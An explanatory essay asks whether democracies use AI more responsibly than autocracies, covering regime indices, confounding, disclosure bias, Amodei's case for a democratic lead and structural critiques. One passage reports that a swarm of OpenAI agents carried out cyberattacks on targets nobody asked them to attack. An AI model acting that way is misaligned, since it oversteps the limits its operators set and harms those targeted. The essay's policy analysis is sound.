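# Do Democracies Use AI More Responsibly? What Regime Type Predicts

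## What regime type means and what it is supposed to predict

Many politicians, AI companies and analysts believe that democracies will build and use artificial intelligence more safely and with more restraint than autocracies. Regime type means the kind of political system a country has, which political scientists usually place on a scale from autocracy to liberal democracy. In an autocracy, the public cannot remove its rulers through free and fair elections. A liberal democracy holds competitive elections, and its courts, legislature and civil liberties also limit the government.

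The claim already appears in policy advice. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a comment for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, urge democratic governments to set out where facial recognition and other AI surveillance are permissible, because authoritarian exporters are otherwise filling the gap with their own norms. On this reasoning, it matters which kind of government is behind a technology. But Carrozza and colleagues reject the common, related assumption that AI favours autocracies because nobody there can hold its users to account. In their view, the effects vary with a country's institutions, the strength of its civil society and how it adopts the technology.

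### How researchers measure regime type

Many quantitative studies of war and repression use the Polity score. The Center for Systemic Peace's *The Polity Project* scores countries on a 21-point scale, from -10 for a hereditary monarchy to +10 for a consolidated democracy. Its researchers build the score from six measures, which cover how a country chooses its executive, what constrains that executive and how open political competition is. They suggest grouping countries into autocracies (-10 to -6), "anocracies", or mixed or incoherent systems (-5 to +5), and democracies (+6 to +10). None of the six measures covers how many people may vote, which helps explain why Polity and other indices rate the nineteenth-century United States so differently. The public scores stop at 2018, and the project lost its US government funding in February 2020. Studies of chatbots, or of AI in recent wars, therefore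 have to carry old scores forward or use another measure.

The usual something else is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg for which thousands of scholars and country experts rate 202 countries and territories. Several experts judge each characteristic, and a statistical model turns their answers into a best estimate with an upper and a lower bound. V-Dem publishes a continuous index from 0 to 1 and also sorts countries into four categories. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, give this count for the end of 2025:

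| Category | What puts a country there | Countries | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | 35 | 28% |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections, but too little freedom or fairness | 57 | 46% |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with freedom of expression and association | 56 | 19% |
| Liberal democracy | All of that, plus courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, civil liberties and equality before the law | 31 | 7% |

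That makes 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. The experts are uncertain enough that 13 of the democracies might be autocracies and 8 of the autocracies might be democracies, so there could be anywhere from 74 to 95 democracies.

Israel's classification depends on the index and the cutoff used. Its last public Polity score is +6, the lowest that Polity counts as a democracy. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), a study of the trade in facial recognition technology, sets the cutoff at 7 instead, which puts Israel among the "autocracies and weak democracies" with China (-7) and Saudi Arabia (-10). The paper twice describes this group as countries below 6, which would leave a country scoring exactly 6 in neither group, but its map and summary table use 7. V-Dem's researchers call Israel an electoral democracy that lost the "liberal" label in 2023.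 Citing Israel's military use of AI as evidence about what democracies do therefore involves choosing a classification, and that choice can change the conclusion.

Israel's classification depends even more on which territory is counted than on where the cutoff is set. The book chapter *How the Israeli Regime Is Classified?* reviews decades of argument among specialists. Those who consider only Israel within its 1949 borders generally call it a democracy or a partial one, depending on how demanding their definition is. Specialists who count all the territory between the Jordan and the Mediterranean, including the West Bank and Gaza, classify it as not democratic. V-Dem rates the West Bank and Gaza as separate units, so what Israel does there has little direct effect on Israel's own score.

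The measures are still useful. Our World in Data's *Democracy data* (2022) compares seven of them and finds that they readily distinguish Norway and Chile from North Korea and Saudi Arabia. The problems arise with countries in the middle of the range and countries whose regimes are changing. India has a Polity score of 9 for 2018, but V-Dem classifies it as an electoral autocracy, so the two measures disagree about whether roughly a sixth of the world's population lives in a democracy. The Center for Systemic Peace has given the United States a Polity score of 0 since January 2025, while V-Dem still classifies it as an electoral democracy.

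### Whose regime, which outcome, and towards whom

In 2018 the German company Bosch equipped the bridge that links Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao with a security system, and Beraja and colleagues count the sale in their data on surveillance AI. Bosch is the developer, the company that makes the system. The buyer is the foreign government or firm that imports it, here on the Chinese side. The user is whoever puts the system to work, here the bridge's operator and also the police if they draw on its output. V-Dem rates Germany a liberal democracy and China a closed autocracy, so the claim that democracies use AI more responsibly predicts responsible use on the bridge if the developer's regime counts, and the opposite if the user's does.

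Some evidence suggests that the buyer's regime type matters more than the seller's. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024), which draws on Beraja's data, weak democracies that imported surveillance AI became more autocratic whether the seller was Chinese or American. Mature democracies did not, even when they bought from China. This does not show that the technology caused the change, since leaders who were already dismantling democratic institutions may have bought it to help them do so.

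The buyer's regime can also change after the sale, so a system that a democracy buys may spend most of its working life under another kind of government. Carrozza and colleagues point out that once a government has linked a facial recognition network to its national identity database, the network is hard to remove, whoever is in power. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025.

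"Responsible" can also mean two different things, safety or restraint. Safety means a low risk of accident, loss of control or misuse, for instance by someone who steals the software. Restraint means not using a capability one has, or limiting its use by rules that one keeps even when they put one at a disadvantage. A government can have either one without the other. A camera network that rarely misidentifies faces and that hackers cannot enter does well on safety, but a government can still use it to follow everyone who attended a protest. Conversely, an army might strictly ban letting software choose targets, yet store that software on a badly secured server. Evidence about testing at AI companies is therefore relevant to safety, but it mostly leaves open how police forces and armies will behave.

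Elections, courts and a free press give a government reasons to treat its own citizens with care. Foreigners cannot vote in those elections and often have no standing in those courts, so the government may be less careful with them. Because the indices describe how a country governs its own people, a liberal democracy could bomb carelessly abroad for years without losing its rating.

Claims about domestic use have the reverse problem, because they are partly true by definition. V-Dem's liberal democracy index includes respect for civil liberties, so a government that used cameras to monitor its critics would score lower and might eventually stop counting as a liberal democracy. If liberal democracies are found to spy less on their own citizens, that is partly because of how V-Dem defines them. Outcomes outside the definition, such as accidents, exports and the treatment of foreigners, are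 a fairer test.

### What "predicts" requires

Suppose democracies do have the better record on average. That falls short of showing that regime type predicts the record, because democracies also tend to be richer, and wealth pays for testing, trained staff and working courts. A confounder is a third factor of this kind, which goes along with regime type and may be the real cause of a difference. Take an invented world of 100 countries and ask in how many the police keep to written limits on facial recognition:

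| | Democracies that keep the limits | Autocracies that keep the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Rich countries | 32 of 40 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Poor countries | 3 of 10 (30%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| All countries | 35 of 50 (70%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |

Overall, the democracies lead by 30 points, but they have no lead among rich countries or among poor ones. They look better only because more of them are rich. Researchers who "control for" wealth compare countries of similar wealth in this way.

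In this world, someone who knew only a country's regime type could still guess fairly well. But few people know so little. An official who has to approve an export can look up the buyer's income in a minute, so the useful question is how much regime type adds to a prediction based on easily found facts like income.

Comparisons between regimes also need to control for threat and military spending. A country under attack has less time for legal review and more reason to accept risk, whatever its constitution. Spending matters because it affects which weapons a state has, and a state without armed drones is not showing restraint by not flying them. But if democracy helps to make countries rich, controlling for wealth removes part of democracy's effect, so careful researchers can disagree about whether to control for it.

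With several factors in play, researchers usually fit a regression, an equation that gives each factor its own weight. Suppose that someone scores countries' restraint from 0 to 100 and arrives at this (the numbers are invented):

restraint = 20 + 1.5 × Polity score + 0.4 × income per head in thousands of dollars

The coefficient of 1.5 on the Polity score means that, of two countries with the same income, the one that is a point higher on Polity scores 1.5 points higher on restraint, on average. Between a country at -7 and one at +8, the expected gap is 15 × 1.5, or 22.5 points. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary across repeated samples, and a rough 95% range extends two standard errors on either side of the estimate. A standard error of 0.5 gives a range of 0.5 to 2.5, which excludes zero, while a standard error of 1.0 gives a range of -0.5 to 3.5, which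 is compatible with no effect.

Compared with mature democracies, autocracies and weak democracies import more surveillance AI relative to other advanced technology, but they are not more likely to import it overall. Beraja and colleagues estimate the relative difference at 0.033, with a standard error of 0.007, and it stays between 0.024 and 0.033 as they add controls for borders, language or geography. However, these countries also buy less of the other technology (a coefficient of -0.038). Together, the two coefficients imply that autocracies and weak democracies are about half a percentage point less likely than mature democracies to import surveillance AI from a given seller. All four versions of the comparison control for the size of the economy and for distance, but none controls for military spending or threat.

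A difference between regime types also has to hold in cases that were not used to find it. The standard check is to fit the equation on 80 countries, for example, and then test whether regime type and income together predict the outcome in another 20 better than income alone. This is hard to do for AI because the cases are recent and most leading developers work in just two countries, the United States and China. Those countries differ in regime type but also in law, market size, access to chips and much else, and two cases are too few to separate these factors. Much of the argument about AI therefore relies on older evidence about how regimes fight and police, and assumes that the pattern will carry over.

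Disclosure bias arises because open countries report their failures and closed ones hide them. Suppose an open country has 20 serious AI failures in a year, and journalists, courts and regulators uncover 80% of them. A closed country has 60, of which 10% come out. An outside observer would count 16 failures in the open country and 6 in the closed one, and conclude that the open country is nearly three times as bad, although it had only a third as many failures.

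The bias can also run the other way, because American firms might not disclose sales to autocracies that would embarrass them at home. China's sales would then look more skewed toward autocracies than they are, relative to other countries' sales. To check for this, Beraja and colleagues repeated their comparisons of China with the rest of the world, leaving out the United States, and the results barely changed.

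That remedy worked because they could drop the suspect country. Researchers usually can't, because a free press is part of what makes a country score as a democracy. Countries that differ in regime type will therefore nearly always differ in how much they disclose, and no control variable can fully separate the two. Better evidence comes from sources that don't depend on a government's candour, such as contracts on file in the other country, investigators at bombing sites, or AI models that anyone can download and test.

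## The argument that democracies will use AI more responsibly

Dario Amodei has made the fullest case that democracies should be the ones to build the most powerful AI. He is chief executive of Anthropic, an American company whose Claude models compete with those of OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies. In essays from 2024 to 2026, he first set out a plan for democracies to win the AI contest, then added one for them to slow AI development together.

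Amodei's 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposes a strategy for governments. As *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* describes it, democracies would form an informal coalition, work closely with private AI companies and keep advanced chips away from authoritarian countries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority (Amodei's "stick") and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that stop competing with it. It would then use AI to get past censorship in autocracies. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark says that Amodei and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, call this strategy the "entente". Tegmark thinks it harms US national security.

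Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) gives the main reason for wanting democracies ahead in AI. Dictators today need people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how cruel most people will be. A dictator would not face those limits with AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each able to work alone for days or weeks.

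Amodei worries most about four uses of AI. Swarms of armed drones could defeat any army and follow every citizen around. Surveillance software could read all electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never said so outright. A personal chatbot that someone had used for years could reshape their opinions, and an AI strategist could advise a ruler on how to combine all of this. Amodei doubts that other countries could defend themselves if only one country's military had such AI. He fears that these uses together could lead to a worldwide totalitarian dictatorship.

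### The abusers Amodei names

Amodei ranks democracies with strong AI industries second among the likely abusers of AI, behind the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and ahead of every other autocracy. He puts the CCP first because China combines strong AI companies with an autocratic government and a surveillance state that already uses AI against the Uyghurs. The order makes sense because he considers access to AI and political power as well as records of repression. North Korea, for example, is extremely repressive but has no significant AI industry. Non-democratic countries with large data centres, which their governments could seize, rank third, followed by AI companies.

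Amodei says it is awkward for the head of an AI company to include AI companies in this list. But they have the computing power and expertise, and some have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, whom they could in principle brainwash.

His worry about dictators leads him to worry about democracies too. Democracies have safeguards against turning the army and the intelligence services on the population, but a small group might get around them because AI tools need so few operators. He adds that some safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. He would therefore rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He finds autonomous weapons and AI strategists harder to judge, because democracies may need them for defence. For these, he asks for close scrutiny and enough "fingers on the button" that a handful of people could not command a drone army.

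Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), turns some of this into proposals for US law. These include a ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the country. The essay also suggests that judges or a legal review panel might hold an "off switch" for autonomous weapons in general, and argues that people facing legal action by the government should have AI at least as capable as the government's. Amodei also writes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI.

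Amodei thinks democracies are likely to use AI more responsibly than autocracies, provided that they pass laws many of them do not yet have, which is far from saying that they can be trusted with it.

### Why democracies would coordinate first

By September 2026 Amodei had become convinced that AI was improving too fast. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposes three steps:

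1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

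The steps need not happen in that exact order, but Amodei has several reasons for not waiting for a deal with China, including the risk of cheating. The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026), a critical commentary on his essay, reports his argument that a country could shift the balance of power by secretly breaking an international agreement, so any agreement would have to be highly verifiable or so narrow that a violation would not be catastrophic. He wants evaluators inside the companies to check that they keep their promises, and American companies can let them in without waiting for Beijing.

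Another reason is bargaining power. Anthropic's *2028*, a May 2026 policy paper, argues that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. It also argues that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models before testing them properly, and make governments reluctant to regulate.

The lead also limits how much democracies can slow down. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that any slowdown must be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes. If American companies are eight months ahead, for example, they can spend up to eight extra months on safety work before a Chinese project that has not slowed down catches up.

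This explains why restrictions on chip sales appear in an essay about safety. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for research on controlling AI. But in May Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months", and thought that tighter export controls and a crackdown on copying American models might extend it to 12 to 24 months. On these figures, the existing lead is probably too short for the slowdown he wants, so he would lengthen it by blocking Chinese access to chips.

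In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) keeps the same order of steps and names China as the partner for the last one. He would keep export controls in place during the talks. He again rejects a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The plan depends heavily on Chinese AI projects being more dangerous than American ones. In the September essay, quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei says that Chinese projects would run the risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that even if they avoided an accident, they could let China dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard thinks Amodei asserts this more than he demonstrates it.

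### The argument in premises

Amodei does not set out his case as a formal argument, but it comes to something like this:

1. Within a few years, somebody will have AI that can do the work of millions of skilled people, including soldiers, police officers and censors.
2. Rulers have always needed many people to carry out repression, and some of those people refuse. AI of this kind removes the need for them.
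3. Democracies also limit their governments through elections, courts, a free press and companies that can refuse. Autocracies mostly lack these checks.
4. So a democracy is less likely to abuse powerful AI, and more likely to stop if it does.
5. AI helps to build better AI, so the leader's advantage may grow until nobody can catch up.
6. No treaty can yet assure each government that the others have stopped.
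7. So democracies should get there first, keep the technology from autocracies and bind themselves by law.

Studies of how regimes behave can test whether democracies are less likely to abuse AI, but they provide little evidence on whether a lead would keep growing or a treaty could work. Someone could therefore accept that democracies are more restrained and still reject the conclusion, for example because hurrying to stay ahead makes an accident more likely.

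Another problem is that elections and courts constrain the government that uses a system, while the conclusion is about which countries develop it. Anthropic connects the two by saying that the political system in which people create the most advanced AI will shape the rules for using it elsewhere. That may happen, but it isn't automatic. German courts, for example, have no authority over how the operator of the bridge to Hong Kong uses Bosch's security system.

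Amodei's answer is to control who gets the technology. The coalition of democracies in *Policy on the AI Exponential* would share chips among its members, deny them to adversaries, and require every member to reject AI-powered repression. Countries that are "less naturally aligned" could join later if they met the coalition's standards. Regime type would therefore determine the founding members, but later members would be admitted based on their conduct. If a government's conduct is that easy to check, regime type may be needed only to predict how the government will behave once it has the chips.

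### How each check would work

The argument that democracies will use AI more responsibly assumes that a democracy's interior ministry would face several obstacles if it wanted software that reads people's messages and lists the government's critics.

Liberal norms may stop an abusive AI project before it starts. An official who has worked for years in a system that treats political spying as a scandal may never suggest using AI for it, or may drop the idea when a ministry lawyer objects. This could be the most important check, and it is the hardest to study because a plan that nobody proposes leaves no record.

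The ministry also needs a supplier. In a democracy a company can turn down the contract without its owners risking prison, and its engineers can resign or protest. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. More recently, Anthropic has been in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models. But a refusal only works if the ministry can't easily replace the supplier, and it will usually find another company willing to take the contract.

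If the project goes ahead, a journalist may find out. That takes a source willing to talk, laws that protect the source and an editor who isn't afraid of the ministry. Publication doesn't shut down the software, but it lets the people on the list know they have grounds to go to court, and it gives voters a reason to be angry.

A court can then stop the ministry, but only if someone affected has the right to sue and can prove what happened, a law forbids it, and the government obeys the ruling. Amodei himself thinks US law has a gap here, because the government could constitutionally record every conversation held in public. Sorting through all those recordings used to be impossible, but AI could transcribe them and piece together the loyalties of most citizens. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he points to another gap, which lets American agencies buy data that people have shared with private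 companies and analyse it in bulk. Courts can't stop surveillance that is legal, so this check depends on legislators updating the law.

Voters are the last check on government abuse of AI. To punish an abuse, they must know about it, object to it more than they like the government's record on taxes or crime, and have someone else to vote for. Most of the effect should come earlier, from ministers who avoid the abuse because they expect it to hurt them at the next election. This deterrent is weaker when the people targeted belong to an unpopular minority, because many voters may not mind. It is also weaker when the next election is three years away, because the technology changes every few months.

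How much protection all this gives depends on whether the checks work independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the five has a 30% chance of stopping the project. If they are independent, the chance that at least one stops it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. But courts and voters can't act on a project they haven't heard about. Suppose instead that norms and suppliers each have their 30% chance, the press has a 30% chance of exposing the project, and courts and voters get their 30% chances only after exposure. Then the checks stop it about 58% of the time. That is still much more protection than in a country with none of these checks, which is enough to support the argument. However, a government that keeps its use of AI secret disables more than one check at once.

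AI could weaken some of these checks by reducing the number of people who work on a project, and so the number who might refuse or leak. This applies in democracies as well as dictatorships.

### Average conduct and the worst case

The claim that democracies are less likely to abuse AI can mean two things. The first is that democracies behave better on average, across ordinary decisions about police cameras, weapons and exports. The second is about the worst case, in which an autocracy gains a decisive lead in AI and nothing inside the country can stop the government from using that lead as it likes.

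If democracies use AI more responsibly on average, existing data should show it. Among countries with similar wealth and threats, democracies should misuse surveillance less, harm fewer civilians with AI-assisted weapons, and follow their own rules more often when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. They should also change their practices more often after someone exposes a failure.

The worst-case claim could be true even if democracies and autocracies behaved identically today. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each kind of government does 10 units of harm through everyday misuse, and that a permanent AI tyranny would do 1,000. If a democracy with a decisive lead in AI has a 2% chance of becoming such a tyranny and an autocracy has a 20% chance, the expected harm is 10 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 30 for the democracy and 10 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 210 for the autocracy. The difference comes entirely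 from the two probabilities, and nobody has data to estimate them because no country has yet had a decisive lead.

Indirect evidence could come from how repression changes as AI makes it easier. If human enforcers are what holds autocrats back, repression should grow much more in autocracies than in democracies. Anthropic cites Xinjiang, where security agencies use facial recognition and collect biometric data on a scale that people alone could not manage. That fits the claim, but without a comparison with democracies that had the same tools, it does not show how much the regime matters. It would also help to know how often democratic institutions have stopped a leader from using the security forces against opponents. A democracy that wins the lead in AI could also later cease to be democratic.

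The atomic bomb may be the closest precedent for a decisive lead. The United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to disarm the Soviet Union. But it had already dropped two bombs on Japanese cities, and it had few bombs in the first years of its monopoly. This is one case, and people can read it either way.

Amodei answers two objections to the worst case. The first is that nuclear weapons would deter any conqueror, even one with powerful AI. He thinks such AI might find ways to locate missile submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches, and that a takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never offer a clear moment to threaten a nuclear response. The second objection is that defences will improve along with attacks. He agrees, but only for countries with comparable AI, so it still matters who is ahead.

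He also concedes that even if several powers had equally strong AI and none could conquer the others, each could still repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI of their own. This complicates the case for a democratic lead, which protects democracies from conquest but does much less for people already living under an autocracy with AI good enough to repress them. Their prospects depend almost entirely on whether export controls, pressure or help from outside can reach them.

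### Other holders, and what they stand to gain

Others agree with Amodei that the United States must lead, but draw very different conclusions from it. In a *Washington Post* article in July 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented a choice between AI led by the United States and its allies, which would spread the technology's benefits, and an authoritarian alternative. Among other things, he wanted many more data centres and power plants, which OpenAI needs for its business. In 2025 OpenAI began offering to help other governments build AI infrastructure, as a way of spreading what it called democratic AI. The first partnership was for a site in the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy without political parties. Amodei's list of risks includes this sort of arrangement, in which a company from a democracy puts large data centres under an undemocratic government.

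Google invoked democratic leadership while loosening its own limits on AI. In 2018, after the protests over the drone contract, it promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed those commitments from its AI principles in February 2025. In the blog post announcing the change, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis wrote that democracies should lead AI development, guided by values such as freedom, equality and respect for human rights. In his essays, Amodei starts from the same premise but argues for more limits on what democracies may do.

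The current US government argues mainly in terms of winning. The Patriot Post reports that President Trump said in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI wins," and dismissed some of the warnings about AI as being about things that won't happen. This argument requires only that the United States be ahead, not that democracies be more restrained. The government also differs from Amodei on exports. Its AI Action Plan, which Anthropic cites with approval, promotes sales of American AI technology abroad. Amodei compares selling chips to China, on the theory that spreading American technology helps America win, to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings.

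Amodei thinks companies can use the time the lead gives them to work on safety. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagrees, and in August 2026 he argued that a policy delaying American releases by even a month could put American leadership at risk, as The Patriot Post also reports. Meta has a stake in the question, since Amodei's plan would delay its products.

Anthropic has interests here too. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed the slowdown. It also competes with Chinese models that anyone can download, as a Tsinghua University researcher pointed out in a report described in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the September essay proof that the United States wants technological hegemony. One would expect that response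 from the Chinese government, since Amodei wants to cut off its chip supply.

Export controls and action against copying would help Anthropic against its Chinese competitors, whether or not they helped democracy. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July the company said these competitors were closing the gap by training their models on the outputs of American ones without permission. Shultz calls the company's complaint a commercial concern dressed up as a security threat, though it could well be both.

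Self-interest is harder to find in other parts of the plan. Outside evaluators with employee-like access could embarrass Anthropic, and limits on the pace of development would constrain the leading company as well as its competitors, although they might also help it keep its lead. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. None of this settles whether democracies are more restrained. But most of the people arguing that they are stand to gain if others believe it, so their claims should carry little weight compared with the record of what democracies have done.

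## The argument that regime type is a weak guide

Two groups of critics doubt that a country's political system predicts much about how it will use AI. The first takes a structural view, looking at how threatened and how rich a country is, what it spends on its armed forces and how close its rivals are. It argues that rival states end up behaving alike whatever their constitutions. The second takes a conditional view. It accepts that elections, courts and newspapers restrain governments, but holds that they protect people who can vote, sue or publish, and that they bind the government that uses a system far more than the company that made it.

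### Why rivals might end up alike

The structural view draws on neorealism, a theory of international relations associated mainly with the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz. No world government protects states from one another, so each has to protect itself, and states that neglect their power fall behind those that don't. The steps one state takes to feel safer make its neighbours feel less safe, and they respond in kind. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Even two governments that only want to defend themselves can arm against each other for decades, each copying whatever works for the other.

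The same reasoning applies to AI. An army that fears defeat will take an error-prone targeting system today over a better one next year. Wealth and military budgets, not elections, determine whether it has such a system and whether anyone tested it properly. Alexander Downes similarly traces the killing of civilians in war largely to desperation, and the Carnegie Endowment's index of AI surveillance links use of the technology to military spending.

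Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply this reasoning to the United States and China. They expect states that don't put power first to lose influence to those that do. They also worry that weaker states might hand nuclear launch decisions to AI, and point to the Soviet Union's "dead hand", a system for automating a launch. But this is only one case, and because the Soviet Union was an autocracy, it could also support the view that regime type matters.

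Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States has to keep pace with China, but he objects that Amodei goes from "China is authoritarian" to "China would dominate democracies" without the steps in between. One country could have the most capable models while another had more robots or more factories using AI. Bauschard thinks the important question is whether one side can do something that the other can't counter, and for how long. He also cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that China might move against Taiwan, or try to disrupt American AI, if its leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI. They would be reacting to what the United States could do, and the fact that it is a democracy would not reassure them.

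Defenders of the democratic case can reply that threat depends partly on regime type. Americans, for example, worry little about Britain's nuclear weapons. If democracies alarm one another less, regime type is one of the causes of threat, and a study that controls for threat will hide part of regime type's effect. This is a good point about allies, but it doesn't help the democratic case in the rivalry between the United States and China.

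Defenders also accuse the structural camp of false equivalence. After 2001 the United States feared terrorism and was far richer than China, yet it did not subject a whole ethnic region to surveillance like China's in Xinjiang. A structuralist might cite the West Bank, where Israel uses facial recognition on Palestinians. Whether that counts against democracies depends on how one classifies Israel, and because those Palestinians can't vote in Israeli elections, the example fits the conditional view better than the structural one. Xinjiang is a serious problem for the claim that regime type makes no difference, but structuralists need only the weaker claim that other causes explain more.

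### How a race wears down safeguards

Suppose a government must decide whether to make a company spend three months testing a new model. In this example, which uses invented numbers, skipping the tests raises the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 8%. If an accident would do 500 units of harm, skipping adds 0.06 × 500 = 30 units of expected harm. Suppose elections make a second government fear accidents twice as much, so it counts the harm of an accident as 1,000 units and the expected harm added by skipping as 60. Both governments count falling behind a rival as 100 units of harm. Three months of testing raises the chance of falling behind by 5 percentage points if the rival is a year behind, 50 points if it is two months behind, and 70 points if it is level.

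| The rival is | Expected cost of testing | Government that counts an accident as 500 | Government that counts it as 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year behind | 5 | Tests | Tests |
| Two months behind | 50 | Skips | Tests |
| Level | 70 | Skips | Skips |

Elections change the decision only in the middle row. But a democracy that believes its rival would use AI to build a tyranny will also see losing as worse. If the second government counts falling behind as a loss of 250 instead of 100, the expected loss from testing is 125 when the rival is two months behind, and it skips the tests in that case too. The belief that autocracies are dangerous can therefore make a democracy less careful. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make this argument in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, which compares the AI race to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They think officials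 might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" of AI if the alternative were to fall behind.

Defenders accept much of this. Anthropic says that a close race would weaken safety work on both sides, and Amodei wants a lead partly to avoid the outcome in the bottom row. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the US government would use such a lead to improve safety, and add that an American monopoly on the most powerful AI could empower dictators at home.

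American companies have used China as an argument against regulation for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects many examples. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restrictions in areas such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including to argue for looser copyright rules for training data.

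It is harder to show that the argument about competition with China worked. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but his stated objection was that it covered only the largest models. President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. His adviser David Sacks later said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, so China was a justification found after the decision. Companies also lobby against rules in industries with no Chinese competitors.

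Safeguards can fail even when no one repeals them. In a panel discussion published in *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (Hendrix, 2026), Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations said a data centre in Memphis had seriously harmed people living nearby. Rules that would have protected them existed, she said, but officials had cut the permitting process short in the rush to support AI.

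Defenders can point out that all this happened in public, where opponents could fight back, and some did. California passed a narrower safety law in 2025. Amodei noted in November 2026 that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI) backed steps similar to his proposal to put outside evaluators inside AI companies. He also welcomed a US–China hotline for reporting AI incidents. So a race doesn't always weaken safeguards. But the hotline also needed Beijing's agreement, and a structuralist would say that both governments were responding to the same danger.

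### Whether China is racing

Rivalry can push two states in the same direction only if both feel it. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, University of Cambridge professor Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes that the United States and China both do. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he calls their race for global dominance largely a fiction, promoted almost entirely in the West, often by people who profit from it. He instead sees a race between companies, most of them American. He and Cave had already warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018) that talk of a race might encourage people to cut corners on safety.

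The Transformer article, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, gives the evidence from China. The government's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through industry and doesn't mention human-level AI or superintelligence. The latest five-year plan promises only to "explore development paths" towards general AI. The state has not pooled the country's computing power, which a serious national attempt to build general AI would require. The Chinese company Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

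If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, both the structural view and Amodei's argument need amending. The pressure on American safeguards would come mostly from competition between American companies and from a threat exaggerated by people with a stake in it. The leading autocracy would also be in less of a hurry than the leading democracy, at least to build superintelligence. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) likewise traces the idea of an AI cold war largely to officials and commentators who treat AI as a security matter. Some of the channels involved are democratic, such as Senate hearings, newspaper advertisements and campaign donations.

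Opponents of this argument reply that a secretive government's published plans are weak evidence of its intentions. Wong (2025), in *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative*, reports that President Xi urged China in April 2025 to "secure a competitive edge in AI". The heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build human-level AI, and Anthropic reports that the Chinese military already buys commercial models. Chinese priorities may also have shifted since the AI+ Initiative, because models have improved so much. The evidence supports the conclusion that China was not running an all-out state race for superintelligence when its government wrote those plans, but it doesn't show how China would behave if it thought superintelligence was close.

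Talk of an AI race might bring one about. Verity Harding, formerly head of policy at DeepMind, calls it "a self-fulfilling prophecy" in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai where a Chinese participant said the opening line of America's AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, had made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China.

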